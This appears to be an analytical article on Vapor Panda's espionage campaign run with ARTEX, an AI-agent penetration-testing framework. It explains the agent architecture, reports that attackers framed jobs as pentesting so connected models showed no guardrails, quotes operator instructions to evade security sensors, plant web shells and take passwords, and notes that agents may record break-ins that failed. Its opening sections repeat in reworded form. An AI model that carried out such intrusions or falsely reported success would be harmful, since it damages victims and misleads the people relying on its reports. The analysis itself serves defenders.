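# Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign: more than 200 organizations targeted, nine with confirmed post-exploitation

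## The campaign, the group and the tool

Vapor Panda is a hacking group that the American security company CrowdStrike links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 29, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that the group ran with ARTEX, a framework of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and uses the results to choose the next. The group targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation at nine of them. Post-exploitation is what an attacker does after getting in, such as installing a backdoor or moving to other machines.

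Nine out of 200 is 4.5%, but that is not a safe estimate of the share of targeted organizations that suffered a successful intrusion. CrowdStrike also told the trade publication CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed compromises or cases with moderate-confidence evidence of a successful intrusion, as Kapko reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026). Moderate confidence means that intelligence analysts find a judgment plausible and have evidence for it, but nobody has confirmed it. The first figure suggests a broad campaign that mostly failed, while the second suggests that the agents got into most of their targets. Working out how often the attack succeeded requires knowing what each figure counts.

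### Who Vapor Panda is

CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021 and used to call it VexatiousTemper, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). "Panda" is the company's suffix for groups it ties to China. Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that another security company, Trend Micro, calls Earth Estries. Each company defines its groups from the intrusions it sees, matching them by malware, servers and working habits, so two names can cover much of the same activity without covering exactly the same people.

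According to CrowdStrike, as summarized by Bot Mutiny in *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), Vapor Panda has mostly targeted governments, think tanks, and energy and extractive companies since 2021. The October campaign was the first in which CrowdStrike saw the group use AI tooling. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that the group's target list grew at the same time. The new list includes chipmakers, drug companies and banks, which the earlier description does not mention.

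CrowdStrike does not think the group's purpose changed. In a passage quoted by The Hacker News, its analysts describe an "established access-development mission", which means getting into networks and keeping a way back in for later use. On their reading, ARTEX let a small team pursue that same mission against more organizations at once. This is plausible, though "first observed" covers only what CrowdStrike saw, and Vapor Panda may have tried AI tools earlier without the company seeing it.

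### Eleven days in October

The activity began on October 17, 2026. CrowdStrike traced it to a single controller, the attacker's server that runs ARTEX. Through this server, a human operator gives ARTEX's agents targets and goals and intervenes at decision points. Over 11 days, the operator used it to direct exploitation activity at more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, or about 18 new organizations a day. CrowdStrike published its count a day or two after that period ended, and Kapko wrote on October 30 that the campaign was still active, so the final total may well be larger.

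Reports on hacking campaigns usually start from the victims' machines, but here the analysts could also examine the attackers' side, because the controller intermittently exposed its tools, target lists and agent transcripts to the internet. The transcripts record each agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. Some entries are labeled "human instruction" in Chinese, with timestamps in China Standard Time. This material is good evidence of how the operation ran but weaker evidence of who ran it. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the story about it on the news site BleepingComputer cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The attribution and nearly all the figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells a product that the attackers were trying to avoid.

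Foreign ministries were prominent targets, including ones in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. In one European country, which CrowdStrike did not name, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency and the prime minister's office, as well as defense, justice, finance and intelligence bodies. It also targeted a Middle Eastern interior ministry. In the United States, a single engagement covered 19 organizations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defense, nuclear and financial sectors, and the group also targeted American think tanks. The telecommunications companies it targeted were in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines.

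That list mixes organizations the agents broke into with organizations they only tried to break into; Kapko introduces it as "targets and confirmed victims". The count of 200 likewise covers organizations the attackers aimed activity at, whether or not they got in. The list is also short, since The Hacker News itemizes only about 35 entities. That leaves some 165 about which the public knows little beyond a region or a sector. How well defended those organizations were would matter a good deal for interpreting any success rate.

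### How ARTEX works

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. ARTEX uses agents to do the repetitive work that takes up most of a human tester's time: listing an organization's servers, checking what software each one runs, trying known flaws, and recording what worked.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) gives the clearest account of the tool's design, and Zorz adds how Vapor Panda used it. The operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language. A main agent passes work to planner agents, which break it into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, for example by scanning a range of addresses or trying a password on a login page. Everything they learn goes into a shared graph, which links records of the organization's assets, the findings so far and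 the state of each goal. The planners use the graph to set the next tasks.

The graph makes a password that one worker finds in a configuration file available to every other worker, including one working on a mail server on the other side of the network. It also lets the system change course. When a route fails, the failure is recorded and the planners try another. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the routes that Vapor Panda's agents worked on in parallel: web applications, cloud accounts, containers, the directory that controls logins on a Windows network, mail and VPN connections.

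ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user has to connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of November 13, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with it. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' servers that researchers have examined, especially DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" models. According to the FBI, this is because they are capable and inexpensive, and show no visible guardrails when the user presents the job as penetration testing. Vapor Panda also ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, and it subscribed to a second, commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Because the models are interchangeable, an attacker who is cut off by one company can switch to another company's model.

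ARTEX also lacks command-and-control software, which an attacker uses to keep control of a machine after breaking into it. Cisco Talos found operators adding their own, and Vapor Panda did too. At the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation, it installed BLOODALCHEMY, a backdoor derived from an older one called ShadowPad. The best-documented victims are therefore ones where the group left something besides ARTEX behind.

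CrowdStrike reported that the planner agents consumed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word in English, so this is on the order of a billion words. But input tokens count everything the model reads, and an agent typically rereads its notes and instructions at every step, so most of that text is probably repeated. The total indicates persistence but doesn't measure how well the intrusion went.

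Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Kapko that human attackers at a keyboard have typically managed up to 40 commands an hour over the past 15 years, and that the company could see more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX. Kapko also writes that requests came as often as every ten seconds, which would be only 360 an hour. The two figures presumably measure different things, perhaps one stream of requests and the combined commands of agents working side by side. A person could not keep up with either rate by typing.

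The FBI calls ARTEX autonomous, and for long stretches it is, but the transcripts show a human operator giving the agents instructions at decision points. One instruction, reproduced in *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), was to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which watches a computer for signs of attack. Others were to write web shells (small scripts that sit on a web server and run whatever commands the attacker sends) or to extract administrators' passwords. The operator chose the organizations and made some of the key tactical decisions, and the agents did the rest.

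### A tool that outlived its withdrawal

ARTEX was less than three months old when Vapor Panda began using it. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 26, 2026, under an open-source license, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Within ten weeks it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, which is quick for a specialist tool. The FBI says attackers were using it by August.

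On October 7, CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), about a separate campaign that ended in data theft. ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, responded in a statement dated October 8, which Cox (2026) quotes in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. Autumn-27 disowned the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", and said ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. The public repository went offline at about the same time. It is unclear whether the developer deleted the code or only made it private, because GitHub shows the same error page in both cases.

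Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. Anyone who had downloaded ARTEX before October 8 still had a working copy, and many people were distributing more. GitHub lets any user duplicate a public project, and YAC News names two of the duplicates, one advertised as a continuously maintained edition and the other an English translation. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of the compiled program into 11 families of copies, some under other names. Neither the FBI nor Google has named the seller of a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. One package on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People downloaded it about 9,000 times, so the backdoor has presumably compromised some would-be attackers.

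How many copies are in use? The best available evidence comes from exposed consoles. An ARTEX installation has a control panel that opens in a web browser, and if its owner leaves the panel reachable from the open internet, a scanning company can find it and count it. The counts so far are these:

- Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on November 5 that the scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 hosts with exposed instances.
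- The FBI gave a figure of more than 1,600 for early November. Press summaries sometimes treat this as the bureau's own count, but it came from outside researchers.
- The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), from December, has 8,427 consoles by IP address, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal from GitHub.

In the latest count, nine in ten consoles appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool. However, I would not rely much on the apparent sixfold growth in a month.

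## The campaign, the group and the tool

Vapor Panda is a hacking group that the American security company CrowdStrike links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published on October 29, 2026, describes an espionage campaign that the group ran with ARTEX, a framework of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and uses the results to choose the next. The group targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days. At nine of them, CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after getting in, such as installing a backdoor or moving to other machines.

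Nine of the more than 200 targeted organizations had confirmed post-exploitation, but that share, about 4.5%, can't safely be read as the attack's success rate. CrowdStrike also told the trade publication CyberScoop, as Kapko reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed compromises or cases with moderate-confidence evidence of a successful intrusion. Intelligence analysts use "moderate confidence" for a judgment that is plausible and supported by evidence but unconfirmed. The 70% figure suggests that the agents got into most of their targets, whereas a 4.5% success rate would mean that most attempts failed. Estimating how often the attack worked therefore requires knowing what each figure counts.

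### Who Vapor Panda is

CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021 and used to call it VexatiousTemper, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). "Panda" is the company's suffix for groups it ties to China. The group overlaps with one that another security company, Trend Micro, calls Earth Estries, but the two names may not cover exactly the same people. Each company defines its groups from the intrusions it sees, matching them by malware, servers and working habits.

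Since 2021, Vapor Panda has mostly targeted governments, think tanks, and energy and extractive companies, according to CrowdStrike's account as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The October campaign was the first in which CrowdStrike saw the group use AI tools. Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) notes that the group's target list grew at the same time. The new list includes semiconductor, pharmaceutical and financial organizations, which the older description does not mention.

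CrowdStrike thinks the group's purpose stayed the same. In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, its analysts describe an "established access-development mission", which means getting into networks and keeping a way back in for later use. They think ARTEX increased the campaign's reach by letting a small team target more organizations in a given time. This is plausible, though Vapor Panda may have tried AI tools before CrowdStrike first saw it use them, in places the company could not observe.

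### Eleven days in October

The activity began on October 17, 2026. CrowdStrike traced it to a single controller, the attacker's server that runs ARTEX. A human operator uses the controller to give ARTEX's agents targets and goals and to intervene at decision points. Over the 11-day window, the agents attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, or about 18 new organizations a day. CrowdStrike published a day or two after the window closed, and Kapko wrote on October 30 that the campaign was still active, so the final total may well be larger.

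Reports on hacking campaigns usually start from the victims' machines. Here the analysts could also examine the attackers' side, because the controller intermittently exposed its tools, target lists and agent transcripts, which record each agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. Some transcript entries are labeled "human instruction" in Chinese, with timestamps in China Standard Time. This material is good evidence of how the operation ran, but weaker evidence of who ran it. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer, which covered the report, cited confirmation from a government or a victim. The attribution and nearly all the numbers come from one company, CrowdStrike, which also sells a product that the attackers were trying to avoid.

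Foreign ministries were prominent targets, including some in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. In one European country, which CrowdStrike did not name, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency and the prime minister's office, as well as defense, justice, finance and intelligence bodies. It also targeted a Middle Eastern interior ministry. In the United States, a single engagement covered 19 organizations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defense, nuclear and financial sectors, and the group also targeted American think tanks. The targeted telecommunications companies were in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines.

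That list, which Kapko introduces as "targets and confirmed victims", mixes organizations that the agents broke into with organizations they only tried to break into. The count of 200 covers organizations the attackers aimed activity at, whether or not they got in. The Hacker News itemizes only around 35 entities, and the public knows little about the remaining 165 or so beyond a region or a sector. How well those organizations were defended would matter a good deal for interpreting any success rate.

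### How ARTEX works

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. It uses agents to do the repetitive work that takes up much of a human tester's time, such as listing an organization's servers, checking what software each one runs, trying known flaws and recording what worked.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains the design most clearly, and Zorz adds how Vapor Panda used it. The operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language. A main agent takes the objective and passes work to planner agents, which break it into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, for example by scanning a range of addresses or trying a password on a login page. Everything they find goes into a shared graph, which links records of the organization's assets, the findings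 so far and the progress toward each goal. The planners use the graph to set the next tasks.

The graph makes a password that one worker finds in a configuration file available to every other worker, including one busy with a mail server elsewhere on the network. It also records when a route fails, so the planners can pick another. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the routes that Vapor Panda's agents tried in parallel: web applications, cloud accounts, containers, the directory that controls logins on a Windows network, mail and VPN connections.

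ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects an external one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of November 13, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with it. On the attackers' installations that researchers have examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially the "Flash" models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI says this is because these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the user presents the job as penetration testing. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek and also used a second, commercial model on subscription, which CrowdStrike could not identify. Because the models are interchangeable, an attacker can switch to another if a company cuts off access to one.

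ARTEX also does not include command-and-control software, which attackers use to keep control of a machine after breaking into it. Cisco Talos found operators adding their own. Vapor Panda installed BLOODALCHEMY, a backdoor derived from an older one called ShadowPad, at the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation, which are the best-documented victims.

CrowdStrike has released one figure for the agents' workload, roughly 1.4 billion input tokens consumed by the planner agents in a single intrusion. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word in English, so this is on the order of a billion words. Most of it is probably repeated material, because input tokens count everything that goes into the model, and an agent typically processes its notes and instructions again at every step. The figure indicates how persistently the agents worked, and an intrusion that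 was going badly could have produced it too.

Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's counter-adversary operations, told Kapko that over the past 15 years human attackers at a keyboard have typically managed up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the company could see more than 1,500. Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, which would be only 360 an hour. The two figures presumably measure different things, perhaps a single stream of requests in one case and all the commands from agents working in parallel in the other, but a person typing could not keep up with either rate.

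The transcripts show a human operator stepping in at decision points, although the FBI calls ARTEX autonomous and it does run on its own for long stretches. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reproduces one instruction in which the operator told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which monitors a computer for signs of attack. The operator also told them to write web shells (small scripts on a web server that run any command the attacker sends) and to extract administrators' passwords.

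### A tool that outlived its withdrawal

ARTEX was less than three months old when Vapor Panda started using it. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 26, 2026, under an open-source license, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Within ten weeks it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August.

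On October 7, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a separate campaign that ended in data theft. The developer, Autumn-27, disowned the attacks in a public statement dated the next day, calling malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" (quoted in Cox, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026). Autumn-27 also said ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. The public repository went offline at about the same time. Whether the developer deleted the code or only made it private is unclear, since GitHub shows the same error page in both cases.

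Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. Anyone who had downloaded ARTEX before October 8 still had a working copy, and other people were distributing more. GitHub lets any user duplicate a public project with a click, and YAC News names two duplicates of ARTEX, one advertised as continuously maintained and one translated into English. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of the compiled program into 11 families of copies, some under other names. There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, whose seller neither the FBI nor Google has named. One package on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, so some would-be attackers may have had their own computers compromised.

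The best evidence of how many copies of ARTEX are in use comes from exposed web consoles. Each installation has a console, and if its owner leaves it reachable from the open internet, a scanning company can find and count it.

- Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on November 5 that the scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 hosts with exposed instances.
- The FBI gave a figure of more than 1,600 for early November. It took the number from outside researchers and added that the true total was probably much higher, because scanners cannot see installations behind firewalls.
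- In December came 8,427 consoles, counted by IP address, in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). As the title has it, 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal from GitHub.

On that last count, nine in ten consoles turned up after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal did not stop the spread. The apparent sixfold growth in a month is less certain, because hosts and IP addresses are different units and a console that moves to a new address may be counted twice. Some of these consoles must also belong to security testers, or to curious people who forgot to set up a firewall, so the number of installations is not a count of attacks.

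### The stages of an intrusion

A count of organizations means little until one knows how far the attackers had got with them. In order, the stages are:

1. Targeting: the attackers pick an organization and aim activity at it, usually beginning with reconnaissance such as a scan of its servers for known weaknesses. The figure of more than 200 belongs here.
2. Attempted access: they try to get in. One common method is password spraying, which means trying a few common or stolen passwords against many accounts.
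3. Successful intrusion: they gain unauthorized access to the organization's systems, however slight. One working password is enough.
4. Post-exploitation: they build on that access. The figure of nine belongs here.
5. Data theft: they copy information out.

The FBI divides ARTEX activity differently, using the phases of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. In that scheme, a single phase called "initial access" covers both attempted and successful break-ins. Separate phases then cover establishing a foothold, gaining higher privileges, exploring the internal network and moving to other machines. An attacker can get far through these later phases and still fail. The FBI lists a case in which ARTEX agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a Windows directory. It also lists attempts, blocked by security software, to move on to the servers that control such directories.

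Web shells make it hard to separate the third stage, intrusion, from the fourth, post-exploitation. Meyers told Kapko that it costs little to run a campaign across 200 targets and drop a web shell. An organization with a web shell on its server and no other sign of trouble has suffered an intrusion. Whether it has also suffered post-exploitation depends on whether the analyst counts planting the web shell as the last step of the intrusion or the first step after it.

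Data theft can also happen out of the usual order. At a Greek government body, the agents forged an administrator's token from old keys and read mailboxes before reaching the internal network. At other organizations, theft may come months later or never, because a group tasked with developing access has done its job once it has a reliable way back in.

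## Establish what each number counts

CrowdStrike's figures for the campaign refer to different stages of an intrusion. Most come from the written report of October 29, but the 70% figure comes from a statement to CyberScoop, and a journalist may have calculated the 140 in CyberScoop's headline by multiplication. The table lists the figures roughly in order of stage, from targeting to data theft.

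| Figure | What it counts | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 organizations | Distinct organizations that Vapor Panda used ARTEX against from October 17 | Targeting | CrowdStrike's report, via The Hacker News |
| At least 14 countries | Locations of the organizations attacked from one controller | Targeting | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny |
| 19 US organizations | Targets of a single engagement | Targeting | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny |
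| At least 12 organizations | Organizations beyond the nine below that faced password spraying and credential scanning | Attempted access | CrowdStrike's report, via The Hacker News |
| About 70% of targets | Confirmed compromises plus cases with moderate-confidence evidence | Successful intrusion, partly unconfirmed | CrowdStrike's statement to CyberScoop, via Kapko |
| About 140 organizations | Apparently the same cases, as a number | Successful intrusion, partly unconfirmed | Kapko |
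| One further ministry | A "likely" compromise | Successful intrusion, unconfirmed | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny |
| One Middle Eastern interior ministry | A compromise | Successful intrusion | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny |
| Two Latin American foreign ministries | Extensive intrusions | Probably post-exploitation | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny |
| Nine organizations | Confirmed post-exploitation, with the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor | Post-exploitation | CrowdStrike's report, via The Hacker News |
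| One Greek government body | Agents read mailboxes and then reached the internal network | Data theft | CrowdStrike's report, via Bot Mutiny and The Hacker News |

The rows overlap, so adding the figures would count some organizations twice. The interior ministry, for example, is among the more than 200 organizations targeted and may also be among the nine with confirmed post-exploitation.

### The counts in the written report

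The largest figure is a count of "distinct" organizations. Attackers' target files usually list domain names and network addresses, and one ministry can own hundreds of them, so CrowdStrike's analysts had to decide which ones belonged to the same organization. In the European country that CrowdStrike did not name, the group targeted at least seven public bodies, including the presidency and the finance ministry. Governments often run one mail system or network for several such bodies. A break-in to a shared system could count as one intrusion or as seven, and neither The Hacker News nor Bot Mutiny reports a rule for counting such cases.

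The 200 also leaves out what other groups did with ARTEX. CrowdStrike treats the campaign as separate from the ARTEX activity that Microsoft attributes to another group, which it calls Storm-0940. According to Kapko, that activity included a supply-chain attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. A total for ARTEX as a tool would have to include those victims and the South Korean ones as well as Vapor Panda's.

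Bot Mutiny ties the country count to a single controller, whereas the 200 covers the group's use of ARTEX as a whole. Kapko combines the two, reporting 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. That is probably right, since the files on the exposed controller are the likely source of both counts. But if Vapor Panda had a second controller, its targets might be included in the 200 and missing from the country count.

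In the figure of 19 US organizations, an engagement seems to be a job that the operator sets up with its own targets and goals. The figure counts the organizations one job could cover. It isn't evidence that the agents got into any of them.

The 12 organizations targeted with password spraying and credential scanning include American think tanks and European government bodies. Credential scanning usually means searching exposed files and services for passwords or keys that still work. These organizations are in the attempted-access row because the published descriptions don't include a result. If a sprayed password worked at one of them, that was a successful intrusion, and the organization should also be counted in the 70%.

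The attackers also sprayed passwords at the nine organizations. According to The Hacker News, they first installed BLOODALCHEMY there, then sprayed passwords and scanned the network. Once attackers are inside, spraying is a way to reach more accounts and machines rather than a way to get in. An article that mentions only "password spraying against 21 organizations" would mix attempted break-ins with activity that followed successful ones.

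All nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation had the same backdoor, BLOODALCHEMY. Perhaps Vapor Panda installed it wherever it decided to stay. Alternatively, CrowdStrike may have counted an organization only if analysts found the backdoor there. Many intruders get by without a backdoor, using stolen passwords and the remote-access software that a company's own staff use. If Vapor Panda did that somewhere, and CrowdStrike required the backdoor as proof, the victim would be missing from the nine even though the attackers had gone well beyond the first break-in.

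Few of the nine can be identified, even by region. The obvious candidates are the two Latin American foreign ministries, the Middle Eastern interior ministry and the Greek body, though the published summaries don't explicitly place any of them among the nine. That leaves at least five with no public description. The ministry in the "likely" row may be the Central American foreign ministry that The Hacker News lists among the targets, alongside the two Latin American ones.

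### How nine and 140 can both be true

Kapko reports in his headline that Vapor Panda compromised 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. In his opening sentence, he writes "about 140" and attributes the figure to CrowdStrike. The figure appears to be based on CrowdStrike's statement about 70% of the targets, which he includes two paragraphs later. He doesn't mention until then that some of these cases rest on moderate-confidence evidence.

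An organization can be one of the 140 without being one of the nine. Suppose a think tank runs an old file-sharing server. An agent exploits a known flaw, uploads a web shell and runs one command, which returns the server's name. The agent records the success and moves on, and the operator never comes back. CrowdStrike reads all this in the agent transcript, but it has no software on the server and nobody at the think tank has checked the logs. CrowdStrike might well call this a successful intrusion with moderate confidence, but it could not confirm post-exploitation, because there may not have been any.

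Meyers's comment to Kapko about how little effort the group would need to drop a web shell on each of 200 targets is consistent with this explanation. A campaign to develop access would produce many shallow break-ins and a few deep ones, because the deep ones need decisions from a human operator and the shallow ones mostly don't. On this reading, the gap between nine and 140 is roughly what one would expect.

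The gap may also be mostly a difference in evidence. The nine cases are confirmed, while the 140 include an unknown number that are not. If most of the other 131 rest on the agents' records of their own work, the larger number depends heavily on how reliable those records are. Both explanations may be partly true. Outsiders could judge how much weight to give each explanation if CrowdStrike divided the 70% into confirmed and moderate-confidence cases, but Kapko's story does not include that division.

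The written report doesn't fit easily with the figure of 140. CrowdStrike described a particular kind of activity at 21 organizations, the nine with confirmed post-exploitation and the 12 where somebody tried passwords. Even if the attackers got into all 21, about 119 of the 140 would have to be organizations that the published accounts describe only as targets. It seems odd that analysts would single out 12 organizations for password attempts if they had evidence of well over 100 further break-ins. My guess is that the 21 come mainly from CrowdStrike's view of victims' networks and the rest from the attackers' server.

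The 70% figure is probably not in the written report. Kapko attributes the 200 to "a threat report" and the 70% to what the company told CyberScoop. The Hacker News and Bot Mutiny both went through the report's figures, including minor ones, and neither mentions the 70%. A security company would not normally leave out its most alarming number by accident. The analysts may have thought it too uncertain to publish, or they may have finished the count after the report was done. A spokesperson may then have given it to a journalist who asked.

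Someone in the newsroom or at CrowdStrike appears to have calculated the 140 by taking 70% of 200. There were more than 200 targets, and a count of actual cases would be unlikely to equal exactly 70% of that round number. The calculation is also valid only if CrowdStrike's 70% refers to all of the targets. If the company meant 70% of the targets whose transcripts it had recovered, the number of organizations would be smaller.

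No clarification of the 70% seems to have followed. Bot Mutiny's list of open questions, published four days after Kapko's story, includes the second language model, the names of the compromised organizations and the lack of government confirmation, but not the 70%.

In the same story, CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had observed roughly 45 attacks by "agentic adversaries" in September and 126 so far in October. Vapor Panda alone supposedly compromised about 140 organizations in October, so the attack count can't be a count of compromised organizations, let alone targeted ones. An "attack" may be a whole engagement, or an intrusion that CrowdStrike saw on a customer's machines. If it's the second, the company's regular monitoring wouldn't have picked up most of the 140.

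### How the wording changed in the press

Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) attributes the figure of "at least nine confirmed compromises" to CrowdStrike, using "compromises" instead of the awkward term "post-exploitation". Red Code is a security-testing company, so the change was not made by a general reporter confused by the jargon. The phrase may come from BleepingComputer, which had covered the report a day earlier under what appears to be the same headline.

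The change moves the nine back a stage, from post-exploitation to compromise. "Nine confirmed compromises" sounds like the number of organizations the attackers are known to have entered. That number has to be at least nine and could be much higher, because the 70% includes an unstated number of confirmed compromises. Readers would conclude that the agents had definitely entered nine organizations if they saw only Red Code's article, or 140 if they saw only CyberScoop's headline. Both articles trace back to the same company and appeared within four days of each other.

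In a short German-language summary, Cornelißen separates the stages and reports activity after a successful break-in at nine organizations, and spraying and scans at 12 more.

The 200 figure changed in the other direction, from organizations targeted to organizations hacked. According to the summary in the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), the group used AI to break into the systems of more than 200 organizations, though the headline uses the milder verb "attack". The summary also describes the AI as working 37 times faster than humans, a figure evidently reached by dividing Meyers's 1,500 commands an hour by his 40. Both of his numbers are loose bounds, so the ratio is less precise than it looks.

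By December, Madata.GR's *Η κινεζική ομάδα Vapor Panda πίσω από κυβερνοεπιθέσεις σε υπουργεία* (2026) had overstated the claim in Greece. Its summary begins by saying that Chinese spies had reportedly breached about 200 *state* organizations in 14 countries. The figure actually counts organizations that were targeted, whether or not they were breached, and it includes private companies. The site's social media summary refers to cyberattacks on more than 200 organizations, which is much closer to what CrowdStrike reported.

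The word "attack" probably causes most of the confusion. Security writers use it for attempts as well as successes, but in everyday English a person who has been attacked has usually been hurt. A translator or an editor in a hurry then replaces it with "hit" or "breached". The "more than 200" organizations in this campaign were "targeted", and a stronger verb would overstate the figure.

### Where the evidence comes from

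CrowdStrike had two sources of information about the campaign: its threat-hunting team, OverWatch, and the files that the ARTEX controller exposed. OverWatch analysts search data from customers' computers for signs of intruders that automatic alarms have missed. Bot Mutiny credits OverWatch with first seeing the activity from the controller on October 17.

Each kind of material can support a different claim. A target file shows which organizations the attackers meant to attack, though the agents may not have touched all of them. Tools such as web shells and backdoors show what the attackers were able to install. Of the attackers' material, a transcript comes closest to showing what happened at a particular organization. Data from a victim's machine is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the attackers' records.

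CrowdStrike has not publicly matched each count to its evidence, at least in the accounts by Bot Mutiny and The Hacker News. The 200 plausibly comes mostly from target files and transcripts, and the 70% from analysts reading transcripts for signs of success. The nine may rest on data from victims' machines, or on especially clear transcripts in which the operator told the agents to install BLOODALCHEMY and the backdoor then connected back. These two kinds of confirmation would not be equally strong.

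### What the evidence can miss

The most obvious gap in the count is organizations that don't use CrowdStrike's software, because the company can't see inside their networks unless they invite it in. The gap is larger here than in most campaigns because the operator had steered the agents toward machines without the Falcon sensor, so even at a customer, a thorough intrusion might leave nothing for OverWatch to find. This is a good reason to treat nine as a minimum.

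The evidence from the controller also has gaps. The controller exposed its files only intermittently, so CrowdStrike presumably saw a series of snapshots. Between two snapshots, an agent could have started and finished a job, and the operator could have deleted files. If Vapor Panda ran another controller and secured it properly, the exposed server might contain little or no evidence of that controller's victims.

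The cutoff also affects the counts. If the operator added organizations at a steady pace over the 11 days, about half had faced the agents for less than six days when the window closed, and some for only a few hours. Statisticians call such data right-censored because observation stops before every outcome is known. CrowdStrike's report would list an organization first scanned by the agents on October 26 as only a target, even if an intrusion there succeeded in November.

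The cutoff affects the nine more than the 140, because post-exploitation happens after the break-in. Post-exploitation also takes more of the operator's attention, and one operator with 200 targets can't have had much to spare. The operator may not yet have returned to many of the shallow break-ins. The campaign was still active on October 30, so the operator may have gone further into some of them since. The operator may have lost access to others, if the victims learned of the intrusion and changed their passwords.

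### What the evidence can exaggerate

The counts can also be too high, and the main concern is the agents' own records, because a language model can report success when it has failed. For example, some web servers return a normal-looking page for every request, even when the requested file doesn't exist. An agent that tries to upload a web shell and gets such a page when it checks may record that the upload worked. An agent may also find a password in an old leak and record it as a valid login without trying it.

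In ARTEX such a mistake could spread, because the agents share one graph of findings. If one worker wrongly records a server as compromised, the planners may base further tasks on that entry, and several transcripts will then mention a break-in that never happened. An analyst who counts mentions would mistake these repetitions for independent confirmation.

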